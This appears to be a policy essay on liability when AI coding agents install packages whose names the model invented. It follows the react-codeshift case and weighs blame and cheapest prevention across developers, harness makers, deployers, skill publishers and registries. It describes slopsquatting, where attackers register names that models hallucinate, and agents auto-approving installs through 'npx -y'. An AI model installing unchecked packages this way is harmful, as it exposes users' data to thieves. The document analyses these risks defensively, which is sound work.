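When responsibility is hard to trace, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of a person who had little control over the technology.

Her main examples come from nuclear power and transport. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.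 Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was switched off.

An approval prompt can put the owner in the same position. If she had let react-codeshift run, a log would show that she approved it, which would be true but misleading because npx shows little more than the package's name. She wouldn't see that the package is a day old, or that the command came from a skill no person had checked. Eriksen expects most people to press "y" at the prompt.

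However, not everyone close to an accident is in a crumple zone. Elish contrasts her examples with the Therac-25, a machine that gave patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. Its operators largely escaped blame, partly because they could not have known about the fault and partly because the publicity came only after months of investigation. A fair judgement depends on what a person could see and change at the time. The publisher of the 47 skills was under no pressure to answer a prompt and could have tried each command before publishing them. The owner would also be partly at fault if she had approved the package after the harness warned her that it was a day old.

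Blaming the agent doesn't settle who should be held responsible. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because both are causes without intentions. California's AB 316 now bars defendants from blaming the AI in court, but it doesn't specify which person should be held responsible instead.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi focused on prevention instead of blame, arguing that the law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to place the loss on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This approach requires comparing the parties with one another, whereas Learned Hand's test is used to judge whether one party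 should have taken a precaution.

The model developer could train its model to invent fewer names, which would help everyone who uses the model, including people whose harness checks nothing. But training is expensive, has made some models worse at programming, and can't correct skills already in circulation. The developer's cheapest useful step is probably to measure how often its model invents names and publish the result.

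The harness maker can add one check that covers every user, and the same model can check packages much more carefully in one harness than in another. Simply looking up whether a package exists would have stopped react-codeshift only until someone registered the name, so the check would also have to consider the package's age or publisher.

The deployer is the only party that knows what is on the laptop and what the agent needs. The firm's owner can keep the customer list out of the agent's reach with less effort than anyone else, provided the harness makes this simple.

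The publisher of a skill can try every command before releasing it. In October 2025, one lookup would have been enough to correct the mistake at its source, but by January somebody had to correct it in 237 repositories. The publisher of a malicious package could also easily prevent the harm, but doesn't want to.

**The registry operator** has information the others lack. Any agent that tried to fetch react-codeshift before January would have sent npm a request for a package that didn't exist. A registry that counted such requests could find the invented names requested most often and reserve them before an attacker did. It would need a way to release a name to a legitimate publisher who wanted it.

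The answer therefore depends on the danger:

| Danger | Likely cheapest preventer | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that contains an invented name | Publisher of the skill | Try each command before release |
| A thief who registers a common invented name | Registry operator | Reserve the name first |
| A version with a known vulnerability | Harness maker | Query a vulnerability database before installation |
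| A hijacked release of a genuine package | Registry operator | Protect accounts and scan new releases |
| A component that can read data it doesn't need | Deployer | Confine the agent |

These are judgements, since nobody has measured all the burdens involved. The comparison should consider what each party could find out with reasonable effort, as well as what it already knows. Otherwise, a registry that deliberately ignored its failed requests could say that it had no means of spotting popular invented names.

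One objection is that the principle would burden volunteers, whom the EU's Product Liability Directive exempts. Someone who gives skills away could have to pay for thefts at hundreds of firms because of one wrong word. If that stopped people from sharing, the loss of free software would also be a cost under Calabresi's approach. Most volunteers couldn't pay a huge bill anyway, so the threat of one would add little to the threat of a moderate one. It makes more sense to expect volunteers to correct mistakes and state whether anyone has reviewed their work, but not to pay for a thief's crime.

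Large platforms can also object that if a registry had to pay for every bad package, it might turn away unknown publishers, and only rich companies could afford to run one. Wrongly blocking a package also harms its honest publisher and everyone who depends on it. These are good reasons to limit a registry's liability, but weaker reasons to exempt it from all responsibility. GitHub already sells enterprises a service that can block newly published npm versions, so the disagreement is partly about who should pay for the protection.

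Even a well-designed rule may seem unfair, because the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost need not be the one most at fault. A court could reduce this unfairness by letting whoever pays recover some of the money from those who were careless. But the court would still have to identify the careless parties, which brings back the problem of many hands.

### What registries and marketplaces screen

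Registries already do some screening, but much of it targets older tricks. According to Durnas in *What is Slopsquatting?*, npm rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones. That protects people who mistype a popular name, but it didn't stop Eriksen from registering react-codeshift. Durnas goes a little too far in saying that invented names have nothing to be similar to, since the research she cites classed 13 percent of them as near misspellings, 38 percent as blends of real names, like react-codeshift, and 51 percent as pure inventions.

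Other screening comes after publication. A malicious npm package called "unused-imports" is named much like the genuine tool "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". npm has placed a security hold on it, but Durnas reports that it was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. She can't tell whether these came from AI recommendations, old instructions or other packages that depend on it, and she can't prove that the attacker chose the name because models invent it.

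Malicious skills seem to be rare, since the 2026 analysis of public skills confirmed only about one in 630 as malicious. At that rate, a marketplace the size of ClawHub would contain about 90. The true number could be higher, because the analysis may have missed some.

Some marketplaces publish security audits by outside companies, but the results can be confusing. On 16 February 2026, two companies audited the same copy of react-modernization, one of the skills that had contained react-codeshift. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026) rated it a medium risk because it told agents to download scripts from the web and run them. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *react-modernization* (2026) rated it a high risk and warned people not to use it, because a scanner had flagged "this.ca" as a malicious web address. The same audit noted that such alerts are often false alarms caused by ordinary code such as "this.call",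 and that it had received no files to examine.

Snyk's March audit of another copy also gave a medium rating, and warned that outside material could manipulate the agent. Tessl's *react-modernization*, a page in a different catalogue, also shows a Snyk warning about downloaded scripts, but with a low rating. The copies may differ, so the ratings don't necessarily contradict each other. An owner who saw "low", "medium" and "do not use" would still have trouble deciding what to do.

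The commands that Snyk quotes use the real tool, jscodeshift, so somebody had presumably corrected the invented name in those copies. A marketplace could catch invented names by looking up every package a skill mentions when someone uploads the skill, and regularly afterwards, because an attacker may later register a name that was unclaimed at upload.

### Records of a choice

Eriksen could trace react-codeshift because GitHub keeps a public history of each project. The history showed which change introduced the name and when. It didn't show what the model had been asked to write or whether a person had read the result. Investigating a choice properly requires six facts:

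| Fact | In the invoice example | Where a record may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Let customers download invoices as PDFs | The harness's log of the session |
| Candidates | None, because the agent looked nothing up | The session log, if the agent ran a search |
| Reason | The name came from the model's memory | Only indirectly, in what the agent read beforehand |
| Source | The npm registry | The lockfile |
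| Version | The exact release, and that of every package it needs | The lockfile or a software bill of materials |
| Approver | The owner, a second model or a standing permission | The session log, if the harness notes it |

A lockfile records the exact version of every package an installer chose, usually with the source and a digital fingerprint of the contents. A software bill of materials lists the components in a finished product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to produce one covering at least the packages their product uses directly. Both can help a firm quickly check whether it has a package that turns out to be malicious.

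Neither records why the package is there. A lockfile looks the same whether a programmer spent a week comparing five packages or an agent produced a package name from memory. A package that an agent runs through npx also doesn't normally enter the project's lockfile, so react-codeshift could have stolen the customer list without appearing there. Skills and remote tool servers are usually missing too.

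An agent's reason for choosing a package is the hardest fact to record, because its explanation may not match what led to the choice. A log of what the agent did before choosing is more reliable. If the agent ran no search and opened no registry entry, an investigator knows that it checked nothing, whatever reason it gave. The record should also show whether a person approved this package or the agent relied on a general permission that someone granted months earlier.

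Full session logs can contain customers' data and grow very large. A firm could delete them after a few weeks but keep a short entry for each component with the six facts. The harness maker could automate these entries, since the harness already handles the request, the command and the approval.

### What the configuration scan found

Many projects don't specify which version of a component to use. In September 2026, Kapner and colleagues used their software to scan 3,171 public GitHub repositories, of which 2,660 were working setups for coding agents and 511 were collections of skills.

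| Finding | Setups | Share of all setups | Share of setups with the relevant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skill that approves tools broadly in advance | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 409 | 15.4% | – |

A typical case in the first row is an instruction to start a tool server with "npx -y" and a package name but no version. The same instruction can fetch different code next month even if nothing in the project has changed. The "-y" flag automatically accepts the prompt that Eriksen describes, so nobody sees it. If the server later leaked data, the project's files would not show which version had been running.

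The figures describe what the files contain, not how often anyone was harmed. The researchers searched for projects that advertise agent tools, so private company setups may look different. Some findings were also hard to judge. One researcher who reviewed the findings by hand agreed with the final labels in 93 percent of cases overall but in only 71 percent of the disputed ones.

Kapner and colleagues recommend that project maintainers pin the versions they intend to use and review every update. They also want harness makers to show users the exact version and what a permission allows. Nobody has tested how well these steps work, and a pinned version can still be vulnerable. But a user who approves "version 2.3.1, published yesterday" has made a more informed decision than one who approves only a name, so the record of her approval is a fairer basis for holding her responsible.

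### A named person or a registered agent

Records are of little use unless somebody has to explain them. Thompson's proposal suggests naming in advance a person responsible for how agents adopt components. In a large company, that person could maintain the list of trusted registries, decide when a human must approve a component and review the records regularly. At the small firm, the owner would have this role and would need a harness with sensible defaults.

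Elish's work shows that naming a responsible person can do no more than decide in advance whom to blame. This happens when a company appoints a junior employee who can't change permissions or delay a project. Whoever is named needs enough information and time to judge a component, and the authority to block it. The appointment shouldn't release the harness maker or the registry from their own duties.

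Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a more ambitious system for agents that deal with other companies. They observe that current protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but cannot show who is legally responsible for it. In their system, an independent registry would link each agent to at least one identified person or organisation. Machine-readable legal terms would set the limits of its authority, and a program would check these terms while the agent worked. The responsible party could also withdraw the agent's authority.

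Registering agents would help most when one company's agent passes a task to another's, because each agent could be traced to someone a court can reach. It would help less with the firm with the invoice button, whose customers already know which company held their data. They would need to know who published the bad component. Registering the firm's agent would not reveal that, and a thief could still register a package under a false name. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits, and they have yet to test it in practice.
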